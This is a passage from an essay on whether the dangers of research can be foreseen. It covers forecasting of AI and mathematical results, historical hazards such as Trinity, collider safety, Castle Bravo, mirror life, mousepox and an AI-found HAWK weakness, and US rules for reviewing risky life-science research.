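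The solutions were also fairly conventional. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 submissions by novelty, and none contained a component that was not already in the literature. The test is therefore good evidence that people and models can foresee the results of recombining known methods, but it provides almost no evidence about research that leads to a radically new concept.

Reviewers usually judge a proposal before its experiments are run, and they often disagree. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton asked ten AI safety researchers to score 135 research proposals written by a model. At first, researchers who had judged the same proposals preferred the same one only 53% of the time. After discussion, and counting only strongly confident judgements, agreement rose to 68%. On a selection of pairs with a clear favourite, other researchers agreed with the original choice 77% of the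 time, and the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time.

These figures measure agreement with experts, not whether the proposals would have worked, but they do put an upper limit on how accurate the experts could have been. When two reviewers disagree about which of two proposals is better, at least one of them is wrong, so reviewers who agree 53% of the time can't be right more than about 77% of the time on average.

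### Forecasting a training run

AI developers usually learn what a large model can do by training it. But they can predict one property of the model, its *loss*, quite accurately from much smaller runs, even though training might be an irreducible process, as suggested in the previous section.

A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. As developers use more computing power, or compute, the loss tends to follow a smooth curve:

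L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is the compute, b is negative, and c is a floor on the loss, however much compute is used. Developers train several small models, fit a, b and c to the models' losses, and use the formula to predict the loss of a larger one. The table shows an invented example in which c is 1.5.

| Compute, relative to the smallest run | Loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
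| 100 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.75 | 0.25 |

Suppose a model has a loss of 2, the lowest possible loss is 1.5, and every hundredfold increase in compute halves the gap between them. A model trained with a hundred times the compute should then have a loss of 1.75. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a real forecast of this kind. OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss using models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the compute.

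This is a pocket of reducibility in Wolfram's sense, but a developer can't learn much about danger from it. In the example, a fall in loss from 2.0 to 1.75 means the model typically gives the right word a probability of about 17% instead of 14%. Nobody can tell from this alone whether the model can now write a computer virus.

Specific abilities are harder to forecast because many require a long series of correct steps. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the model fails if it gets any of them wrong. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in a million attempts. With 90% accuracy per step, it will succeed 12% of the time, and with 99% accuracy, it will succeed 82% of the time. Somebody who tested only whether small models could complete the task would see them fail every time and might conclude that larger ones would fail too. Measuring accuracy on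 individual steps would give more warning, but only if the developer had thought of the task.

OpenAI predicted how many of a set of programming problems GPT-4 would solve, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. But simple extrapolation would have wrongly predicted a decline on Hindsight Neglect, a test in which models judge whether a bet was sensible regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on this test until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

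Forecasts of how larger models will perform on particular tasks appear to fail often. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing attempts to make such forecasts from the loss of smaller models and found a close fit to the expected simple trend in only 39% of cases. Small changes to the experimental setup, such as using different data to measure the loss, could change the trend completely.

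TasteVal (2026) reports that the efficiency with which the best models used experiments doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Over nine months, efficiency would grow by about 56% at the old rate and eightfold at the new one. In the same runs, Jaffe and Sherburn found no such break in the quality of the models' final results, which doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A forecaster could therefore have predicted the quality of the results correctly while greatly overestimating how many experiments they would take.

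### What mathematicians expected

Mathematics is a useful test of expert judgement because mathematicians are not missing any facts from nature. If a result surprises them, it is because they had not worked out the consequences of what they already knew.

Until this autumn, many researchers expected the *matrix multiplication exponent* to be 2. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ multiplications, and the exponent is the smallest power of n that any method can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, since the answer has n² entries. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, recounts how the best known method improved from n^2.81 in 1969 to about n^2.371 by 2024. It was natural to expect further improvements to bring the exponent down to 2.

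In October 2026, an OpenAI model found a method for multiplying n × n matrices in about n^2.25 steps, an exponent of 9/4. By the end of the month, *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) had set out an algorithm for it. On 24 November, OpenAI published a proof that no method can achieve a lower exponent, along with a version that a computer can check. For matrices with 10,000 rows, n^2.25 is ten times n².

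Experts also misjudged which results were within reach. In October OpenAI's model proved that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where the Riemann hypothesis (RH) implies there are none. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues quote, called it a result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens recalls thinking of it as "complete science fiction". The proof of the full hypothesis followed about six weeks later.

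The pace of AI progress in mathematics would have surprised anyone who extrapolated from the past. djbinder recalls that in mid-2025 the headline news was that AI systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Little more than a year later, such systems were helping to settle dozens of open problems within a few months.

These examples show that experts can be confidently wrong even when no facts are missing. They don't show how often, because nobody collected experts' probabilities for all these problems beforehand, and people remember the surprises. Most mathematicians also expected Fermat's Last Theorem to be true, and it was. Predicting which way a question will be settled seems to be easier than predicting when, or by what method. For a funder, though, timing can matter as much as the answer. A bank whose security depends on a problem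 being hard needs to know whether somebody will solve that problem in five years or fifty.

### Outcomes missing from the tests

The paper on the matrix exponent also contained a result nobody had asked for. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that the proof includes a new lower bound on how hard it is to tell whether all the items in a list are different. This bound grows faster than the length of the list, while earlier bounds for problems of this kind grew only in proportion to it. Two outside mathematicians noticed the new bound after publication, and apparently nobody at OpenAI had. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) has since added a computer-checked link between the networks used in the paper and ordinary logic circuits.

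Someone could have forecast the matrix exponent perfectly and still missed this. The forecasting tests would not have counted the miss, because they score only answers to questions that someone wrote down. Luo and colleagues offered two possible results, and Bansal and colleagues asked for a single score. Vivalt's questions came from the researchers' own plans, so they covered only effects the researchers already intended to measure. Reviewers often worry more about outcomes that aren't in the plan, and some philosophers doubt that anyone can list all such outcomes in advance.

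A study could test part of people's ability to foresee the dangers of research by asking forecasters to list the harms a proposal might cause, then checking years later which harms had occurred and whether anyone had listed them. The scoring would have to penalise long lists, or forecasters could do well by listing every danger they could think of. The test would still miss hazards that nobody recognised even after the research was finished.

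Forecasts of rare disasters are hard to test because too few disasters occur to score the forecasts against. If none of N similar projects ends in disaster, an observer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/N. With 36 projects, the number of papers in Vivalt's sample, that limit is about 8%. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 projects without a disaster.

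Showing that a reviewer can tell which projects are dangerous would take more than good forecasts of ordinary results. Suppose one project in a thousand goes badly wrong. Even 10,000 projects would include only about ten disasters. A reviewer who had warned about seven of them might simply warn about most projects, so one would also need to know how many of the safe projects the reviewer had warned about.

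Reviewers' warnings are also harder to check once someone acts on them. If a funder refuses a project because a reviewer thinks it dangerous, nobody may ever learn whether the reviewer was right, so a record of approved projects would leave out many of the cases that worried reviewers most. If the laboratory goes ahead with extra precautions and nothing happens, the warning may have been wrong or the precautions may have worked.

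## Historical cases of foreseen and unforeseen hazards

Disasters are too rare for anyone to score forecasts of them, but we can still examine individual cases and ask whether anybody stated the danger beforehand, how they worked it out, and whether somebody had to produce the dangerous thing before people knew of the danger. In some well-known cases physicists ruled a danger out by calculation, and in others experts with every reason to be careful were badly surprised.

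### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Edward Teller worried that the heat of an atomic explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the planet. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. They concluded that the reaction would not happen, and the first test, Trinity, went ahead in July 1945.

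In 1946 Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a calculation of whether a nuclear reaction could spread through the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy, which heats the air around them. But very hot air also loses energy, because its electrons give off radiation that escapes. The reaction can spread only if it produces energy faster than the air loses it. The three physicists found that the losses were always greater, although the margin narrowed as the air got hotter.

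Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger by assuming, in effect, that any two nuclei that touched would react. This made a reaction about 16 times as likely as the highest likelihood experimenters had measured when they fired neutrons at nitrogen. The physicists did not need to know the true figure, only that it was lower than the one they assumed. They also did not need to follow any particular nucleus, because the balance of energy gains and losses is a property of the air as a whole.

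This case is a counterexample to the view that people can only learn about the dangers of new research by doing it. They could not have relied on an experiment to settle the question, because one of the two possible results would have killed everyone.

The paper reporting the calculation called it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but recommended further work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support. It added that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously. At Trinity the light lasted much longer than James Conant, one of the project's leaders, had expected, and for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

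### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start up the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes particles together at close to the speed of light. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes fears that it would create black holes, which the physicist Frank Wilczek did not think credible. Another fear was that it would produce *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that might turn ordinary nuclei into more strangelets until the Earth was destroyed. A third was that a collision might tip space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards at the speed of light.

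The main reply is that such collisions happen all the time in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon for billions of years, many of them with more energy than any collider can produce, and the Moon has survived. The LHC Safety Assessment Group's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) used this argument for the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva and found no danger from strangelets, black holes or the other objects people feared. The argument is attractive because it works even without a good theory of strangelets, since if natural collisions made dangerous ones, the Moon should already have been destroyed.

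But anything a cosmic ray creates when it hits the Moon will be moving fast and may pass through without doing anything, whereas a collider's head-on beams can leave their products almost at rest. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how Dar and colleagues dealt with this difference for RHIC. Dar and colleagues estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would create by colliding with each other in open space, how many of these would slow down and end up in new stars, and how many exploding stars astronomers should then see. They concluded that the risk was below two in a billion per year of running RHIC.

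In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the safety argument used to justify running it. The Earth's survival is poor evidence that planets are safe, because people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. If collisions destroyed nearly every planet, the few remaining observers would still see a similar history of survival. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using evidence about when planets formed, and put the risk below one in a trillion per year.

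### How far to trust a very small probability

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg use the collider reviews to make a general point. A report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion really gives the chance *if the report's argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability of both is one in a million, a thousand times the report's own figure. The table applies the same assumptions to other reports.

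| Chance of catastrophe given in the report | Chance after allowing for a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 10^40 | about 1 in a million |

The last row is realistic. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that physicists have published no figure for the risk of a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but that Michelangelo Mangano, who worked on its safety, spoke at a conference of probabilities below 10^-40. Once a report's estimate is far below the chance that the report is wrong, lowering the estimate further provides no more assurance of safety.

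One in a thousand is, if anything, too low an estimate of the chance of a serious flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet calculation for RHIC had about 30 steps. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%.

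The other number, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, is much harder to defend. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it should be, and the conclusion depends on it. If it is one in a billion instead of one in a thousand, allowing for flaws makes practically no difference to the report's one-in-a-billion estimate. A mistake in an argument for safety doesn't usually make the danger real. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the flaw in the RHIC case, their limit was lower than the old one. But anyone who says the chance is one in a billion even if the argument is flawed needs a second argument, which may also be flawed.

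A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. If each has one chance in 100 of being flawed, the chance that both are is one in 10,000. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano defended the LHC with three arguments. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should at least keep their electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar black holes that stopped inside the Earth, and the Earth has survived. If the black holes were both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than it has left, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarf stars that astronomers can still see. Three arguments are clearly better than one, but these share some physics, so multiplying their chances of failure would be too optimistic.

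Ord and colleagues consider whether their reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. They answer that nobody has suggested how dropping a pencil could destroy the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also accept that their own argument may be wrong, but even someone who is 90% sure it is wrong should raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

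The Large Hadron Collider has run for more than a decade without harming anyone outside it. By Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning, this is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if it had destroyed the Earth, no one would be left to observe that. For dangers of this size, people have to rely on calculations, even though those can be wrong.

### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* puts the predicted yield at 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings puts it at 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. One member of the boat's crew died.

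The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers expected the lighter one, lithium-6, to contribute to the explosion and the heavier one, lithium-7, to do nothing. But lithium-7 did contribute, and Ord and colleagues say it supplied most of the unexpectedly large yield. According to the enthusiasts' website Sonicbomb, J. Carson Mark, who headed theoretical design at Los Alamos, had speculated that the yield might be up to 20% above the calculated figure. For a predicted yield of 6 megatons, that means at most 7.2 megatons, less than half the actual yield.

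Everybody knew beforehand that the Castle Bravo bomb was dangerous, but the size of the danger surprised them. They discovered it by detonating the bomb, although physicists could presumably have learned the missing fact about lithium-7 from a small sample in a laboratory. Computational irreducibility was not the obstacle, because even an otherwise perfect simulation would have predicted the wrong yield if it treated lithium-7 as inert.

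The same laboratory had faced the same kind of gap in its knowledge in the 1946 calculation. The physicists did not know how often nitrogen nuclei would react, so they assumed the worst. The bomb's designers instead assumed that lithium-7 would not react, which was the least dangerous possibility. Designers need a best estimate, because a bomb built on the most alarming assumption about every nucleus might not work. But the people deciding how far away to keep the fishing boats could have used a different number.

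Ord and colleagues cite Castle Bravo as a failure of the model, the description of that particular bomb, and not of the underlying theory, which the designers understood. They contrast it with Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, which he based on how fast the Earth loses heat. Kelvin left out the heat from radioactivity because nobody had discovered it. A reviewer in 1954 could at least have asked what would happen if lithium-7 were not inert.

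### A warning about mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned about *mirror bacteria*, which did not exist, and concluded in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala et al., 2024) that nobody should create them. Many of the molecules in living things could come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves, but life on Earth almost always uses the same one. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would take the other form.

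They reasoned that immune systems, which recognise germs partly by the shapes of their molecules, might fail to notice a germ whose molecules all had mirrored shapes. Natural predators of bacteria might miss it too. *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, by McCarty and Moorhouse, summarises the 300-page technical report that came with the warning. The report claims that mirror organisms could spread across the world, fatally infect people, and drive some species of plants and animals to extinction.

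If the scientists are right, they foresaw the kind of danger and its consequences even though no one had made the organism or knew how to make it. That would count against the view that a radically new hazard cannot be imagined until it exists, though the harms, disease and extinction, were easier to foresee because they are familiar.

The warning against making mirror bacteria may also be wrong. McCarty and Moorhouse call the risks uncertain and say that "it is best not to find out". If everybody agrees, nobody will ever see whether a mirror bacterium would have spread or starved. Scientists can still test parts of the argument, though. A single mirror molecule cannot reproduce, so studying how an immune system responds to one is far less risky than making a living mirror cell. Evidence that immune systems deal well with mirror molecules would weaken the warning without anyone having to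 make the organism.

There also seems to be time to act. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years before anyone could create such an organism, and quotes Nobel laureate Jack Szostak, one of the scientists behind the warning, as saying it is "probably quite some ways off". *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* reports that when the warning appeared, its supporters were already planning meetings, including one at the National University of Singapore, to examine the findings and discuss how to prevent the risks. A funder who hears of a danger this early can refuse to fund a first step that is harmless in itself, an option nobody at Bikini had by the morning of the test.

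### The mousepox experiment

Australian farmers lose a great deal of grain to plagues of mice. In the 1990s Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra were trying to control the mice with a contagious, genetically altered mousepox virus that would make females infertile. Mousepox doesn't harm people. The Atlantic Monthly's *Designer Bugs* (2002) recounts that the team tested a new version of the virus on a strain of mice that survives even the deadliest known natural form of the disease. They expected no serious harm, but the virus killed the mice, and a later test showed that it could also kill vaccinated mice.

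Smallpox is a close relative of mousepox, and the worry was that the vaccine might no longer protect people if somebody altered smallpox in the same way. Jackson and Ramshaw were unsure whether to publish, but did so in 2001.

People still dispute whether the researchers should have foreseen the result. Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, say that the researchers did not anticipate it. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, report that another group at the same institution thought the result was predictable and that nobody should have attempted the work. Both claims can be true, because a result can be predictable from existing knowledge even if the experimenters did not predict it. If the other group was right, the knowledge needed to predict the result was available at the same institution, and a reviewer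 could have found it by asking other researchers there.

It is hard to tell whether the critics were right, because they made the claim after the results were out, when almost anything looks predictable. They may have had the evidence they needed, but to show it they would have had to write down the prediction before the mice died. A fairer test would be to describe the proposal to virologists who had never heard of the case and ask them what might go wrong, though the case is so well known that such virologists may be hard to find.

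The biophysicist Steven Block had foreseen the general kind of danger. In 1997 he led a study for JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, which warned that genetic engineering could produce germs that were deadlier and better at evading vaccines. Critics told him that this was too futuristic to deserve attention. Block told the Atlantic that he was "enormously relieved" when the mousepox result gave people a real example. But his warning covered such a wide range of research that a reviewer who had read it in 1997 would have had no particular reason to pick out a project on contraceptives for mice.

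The experiment was fairly safe, because the team worked in a containment laboratory with a virus that cannot infect people. As far as is publicly known, nobody had to make a dangerous form of smallpox to learn that one might be possible. But using a harmless relative of smallpox did not protect against the information hazard, because the team had the whole finding as soon as the mice died.

Lewis and colleagues describe mixed reactions to the publication. The Australian government thought it safer to publish, partly because another laboratory might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what it could do. Others thought the paper could only help somebody who wanted to misuse smallpox. Some experts were grateful for it because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and encouraged work on drugs against the disease. Even after seeing the result, experts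 could not agree whether the research had made people more or less safe. They disagreed about who would read the paper and what those readers would do, which more experiments on mice could not have shown.

### HAWK

HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method for proving that a message comes from its claimed sender. Its designers included researchers at Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), and they meant it to stay secure even against quantum computers. They entered it in a contest run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that sets standards for such schemes, where it survived two rounds of expert review over two years.

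On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported a serious weakness in HAWK. A researcher who did not specialize in this branch of cryptography had found it with the AI model Claude Mythos Preview in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. Experts had thought that breaking the smallest version of HAWK would take about 2^64 operations, but the new attack needs about 2^38, 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended, and short keys had been one of HAWK's attractions. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the designers confirmed the finding and withdrew HAWK the next day.

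Earlier researchers had proved that HAWK would be open to attack if a certain mathematical feature was easy to find, but they had not worked out whether it was. The question was therefore already known, and answering it required no new facts about nature, since HAWK's public specification contained all the information needed.

This makes HAWK a better candidate than Castle Bravo for a danger that people could discover only by doing the research. Perhaps nobody could have known that the attack existed without more or less finding it, and finding it meant producing the information hazard. But a different kind of search found the attack in 60 hours after two years of human review had missed it, and nobody has shown that a search must take even that long.

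Judgements made during the search were also unreliable forecasts of the results. Anthropic reports that one of the AI agents working on the problem rejected the key idea as infeasible before a second agent got it to work. In a separate project, the company asked the model to improve the best attacks on weakened versions of AES, a widely used cipher. The early runs ended with the conclusion that there was nothing easy to find. After a researcher told the model to keep looking for something new, it found an attack at least 200 times faster than the previous best, though the attack does not work on the full cipher.

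HAWK's designers entered it in a public contest so that other people would try to break it before anybody relied on it, and no system in use depended on it. SIKE, a candidate in an earlier NIST contest, failed much more completely when researchers found that an ordinary laptop could break it in an hour. Refusing to fund attempts to break such schemes would not make a weak one stronger. HAWK was weak from the day its designers published it, and somebody else could have noticed first. The altered mousepox virus, by contrast, did not exist until somebody made it.

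### Famous cases give no rates

These cases can't show how often people foresee dangers, even though people did so in about half of them. Writers chose the cases because they are famous, and they are famous because something about them was dramatic. Jefferson and colleagues call mousepox the most widely cited example of research that could be misused, but it was one of a very large number of experiments on viruses, most of which produced nothing dangerous.

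Suppose reviewers foresaw 900 of 1,000 hazards and missed the other 100. If writers retell one in 20 of the missed hazards but only one in 180 of the foreseen ones, readers will come across five of each. They would also come across five of each if reviewers had foreseen only 100 hazards and missed 900, and the two retelling rates were swapped. Readers therefore can't tell from the stories alone how many of the hazards reviewers foresaw.

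Some surprises never become public. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got an alarming result, threw out their virus stocks and published nothing. Hazards that people foresee and avoid are even less likely to be recorded, since a chemist who decides not to grind a metal in damp air does not usually write a paper about it.

People also tend to forget false alarms. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise, and they withheld part of their data to prevent misuse. Once other laboratories could study the bacterium, their results contradicted the claim about antitoxins. Withholding the data had made it harder to discover that the danger was smaller than it looked. Far fewer people have heard of this case than of mousepox, and anyone who studies only the famous warnings will probably overestimate how often warnings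 are right.

The historical record could never include an experiment that destroyed the world, because no one would be left to write it. This selection effect makes the absence of feared catastrophes of that size a poor guide to how likely the next one is.

Estimating how often hazards are foreseen would require a full list of projects drawn up before anyone knew how they would turn out. Records of American nuclear tests might serve, if they gave the predicted yield of every bomb and not only of the one that became notorious. NIST's contests might also serve, because the agency publishes the candidates before the attacks on them appear. A count of these candidates and the attacks on them could show how often expert review misses a serious weakness in a new signature scheme, though it would be of little use for viruses.

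## Review rules that judge a proposal before its results exist

A reviewer who is convinced that only the research itself can reveal its dangers can still refuse to let it go ahead, even if nobody has shown that it is dangerous. The reviewer needs only a reason to think the risk is not worth taking, which requires much less than a forecast of the results.

Suppose a project would bring $10 million of benefits if it is harmless and do $5 billion of damage if it isn't. Approving such projects pays on average only if the chance of a hazard is below about 0.2%. The reviewer has to judge whether the chance is below that threshold, and experience with similar projects may be enough for that even if nobody can guess what this one will find.

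Refusing a proposal has drawbacks, beginning with the lost benefits. A funder can at least reverse a refusal the next year, but the refusal doesn't stop another funder from paying for the work. Some dangers, such as the mutation of bird flu, also exist whether or not anyone studies them.

### Tests that refuse safe programs

Programmers routinely put up with this kind of refusal from a *type checker*, which examines a program before it runs to make sure that no step does something senseless with its data, such as subtracting a word from a number. By the same reasoning as in Rice's theorem, no checker can be right about every program. A strict type checker therefore approves only the programs it can show to be free of such faults and refuses all the others. This makes it a *conservative test*, one that never approves a dangerous case but refuses some safe ones.

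A strict type checker immediately rejects a version of the Goldbach program that subtracts the word "cat" from any counterexample it finds. It rejects the program because of the subtraction, without working out whether the program would ever reach that line, which would require settling the conjecture. If Goldbach was right, the checker has rejected a program that would never have gone wrong.

*Static analysis* means examining a program without running it. One method tracks the range in which each number must lie. Suppose x is between 0 and 10, and a program sets y to x − x and then divides 100 by y + 1. A simple analyser treats x − x as one number between 0 and 10 minus another, which gives y a range of −10 to 10. Since y + 1 might then be 0, the analyser warns that the division could fail. The warning is false, because y is always 0, but the ranges don't record that both numbers are the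 same x. The method can produce false warnings like this one, but the true value always lies inside the range, so if the range for y + 1 leaves out 0, the division is certainly safe.

A programmer can also combine conservative tests. If neither of two tests ever approves a dangerous program, the programmer can accept any program that either one approves without accepting a dangerous one. Adding more tests can keep reducing the number of safe programs refused, but not to zero, because a test that approved every safe program and no dangerous one would decide a question that no procedure can decide.

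A refusal is usually a minor setback for a programmer, who can write another program that does the same job and passes the check. In the division example, writing y = 0 is enough. Scientists can sometimes make a similar change, such as grinding metals in argon instead of air. But a virologist who wants to know whether a virus could gain the ability to spread between people can't replace that question with a safer one that has the same answer.

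A review rule strict enough to stop every hazardous research proposal can also refuse many safe ones. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals contain a serious hazard. A strict rule refuses all 10, along with 10% of the safe proposals, so 99 of its 109 refusals are mistakes. A looser rule refuses only 2% of the safe proposals, about 20, but lets one hazard through. The strict rule is better if avoiding that hazard is worth more than the 79 additional safe projects it refuses. If each project is worth $10 million, those 79 are worth $790 million, so the strict rule is better when the hazard would do $5 billion in damage. It probably wouldn't be better if the hazard were a fire that would destroy one laboratory.

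### Listed agents and expected outcomes

American rules on dangerous biological research also judge proposals by what reviewers can see in them. The rules grew out of a case in which review came too late. In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his laboratory had made H5N1 bird flu contagious among mammals. The natural virus rarely spreads between people, but it has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. As Lewis and colleagues recount, a US advisory board recommended against publishing this work and a similar study by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, but by then the results already existed. After a moratorium, the government introduced rules for vetting such research before funding it. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* also traces the rules to the publications that followed in 2012.

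Because a proposal has no results to review, the rules relied on other features. The 2014 version covered seven types of experiment, and only when scientists did them with certain listed germs and toxins. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (May 2024) kept this structure but covered more research. *Dual-use* research is research that people could use for either good or harm. According to Virginia Tech's *Research Categories applicable to the U.S. Government Policy*, a project in the policy's first category had to use an agent on one list, and an outcome on another list had to have already occurred or be one that researchers could "reasonably anticipate."

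A second category covered pathogens that research might make more capable of causing a pandemic. Texas Tech University's guidance on this category separates basic studies, such as how a virus binds to human cells, from work that involves certain kinds of *serial passage*, which it treats as riskier. In serial passage, scientists grow a virus in one animal or dish of cells after another, so that it adapts to them. A reviewer can tell from the methods section whether a laboratory plans to do this, without knowing how the virus will change.

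Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that the new rules would send more studies to special review, though fewer than an earlier proposal would have. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised the government's approach as too weak, gave the policy an A minus and called it much clearer and more specific than the old guidance (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

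### The order of May 2025 and the policy of July 2026

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, institutions had prepared for it when President Trump signed an order on 5 May telling officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order, published by the White House as *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), also called for suspending federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. It defined this as work that could have significant consequences for society and that seeks or achieves any of seven outcomes, including making a germ more harmful or more contagious, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and bringing back an extinct one.

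"Seeks or achieves" is an awkward test for judging a proposal. The mousepox researchers weren't seeking a virus that could kill vaccinated mice, so their project would have met this definition only after vaccinated mice had died.

The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, drops the list of agents and keeps the seven outcomes. It also adds research with a "substantial risk" of achieving one of those outcomes, which a reviewer can at least try to judge beforehand. In effect, the policy uses the likelihood of a listed outcome to sort research that could seriously harm society.

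| Prospect of a listed outcome | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| The research seeks it, achieves it or has a substantial risk of achieving it | Prohibited |
| Experts would give it a "non-trivial likelihood" | Possible after an independent body has reviewed the project |
| Technically possible but highly unlikely | No special review |

The policy does not define these levels numerically. Researchers must state in writing which level applies to their work, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that declare no danger. If a project might be dangerous, its plan must include changes to the experiments that keep it out of the prohibited class. The review can therefore lead to approval, rejection or a different experiment, much as a programmer can rewrite a program.

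The 2026 policy has replaced the 2024 one, but many of the procedures for carrying it out were still missing this autumn. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, will keep the projects it has flagged paused until it issues its own detailed requirements. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed those projects as paused.

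### Missed hazards and safe work refused

Critics usually complain that lists of dangerous agents miss new dangers. Lewis and colleagues thought it easy to imagine hazardous work that the older rules didn't cover. Mousepox is a real example, since it wasn't among the 15 agents and toxins on the 2014 list. Unlike a type checker, which rejects whatever it can't show to be safe, a list allows whatever nobody has thought to add, so it is conservative only about familiar dangers.

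Lewis and colleagues would keep the lists as prompts for caution and add questions about the information a project may produce, such as how much it would add to what anyone can already find. If a weapon requires several pieces of knowledge, the hardest one to discover is the most dangerous to supply. Information that substitutes for money or skill may also be especially useful to people who lack them. When reviewers can't tell how bad a hazard is, Lewis and colleagues advise caution, because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

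The government responded by judging research by its possible consequences. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes this as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a risk-based approach. The change allowed the government to prohibit the creation of mirror organisms, which could not have been on a list of existing pathogens. The policy also counts information hazards as a possible harm of research. Yet it doesn't prohibit purely computational work, even on the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a foreign country or institution that the government lists as a concern. This exemption makes sense if the concern is accidents, but a design can be an information hazard before anyone builds it.

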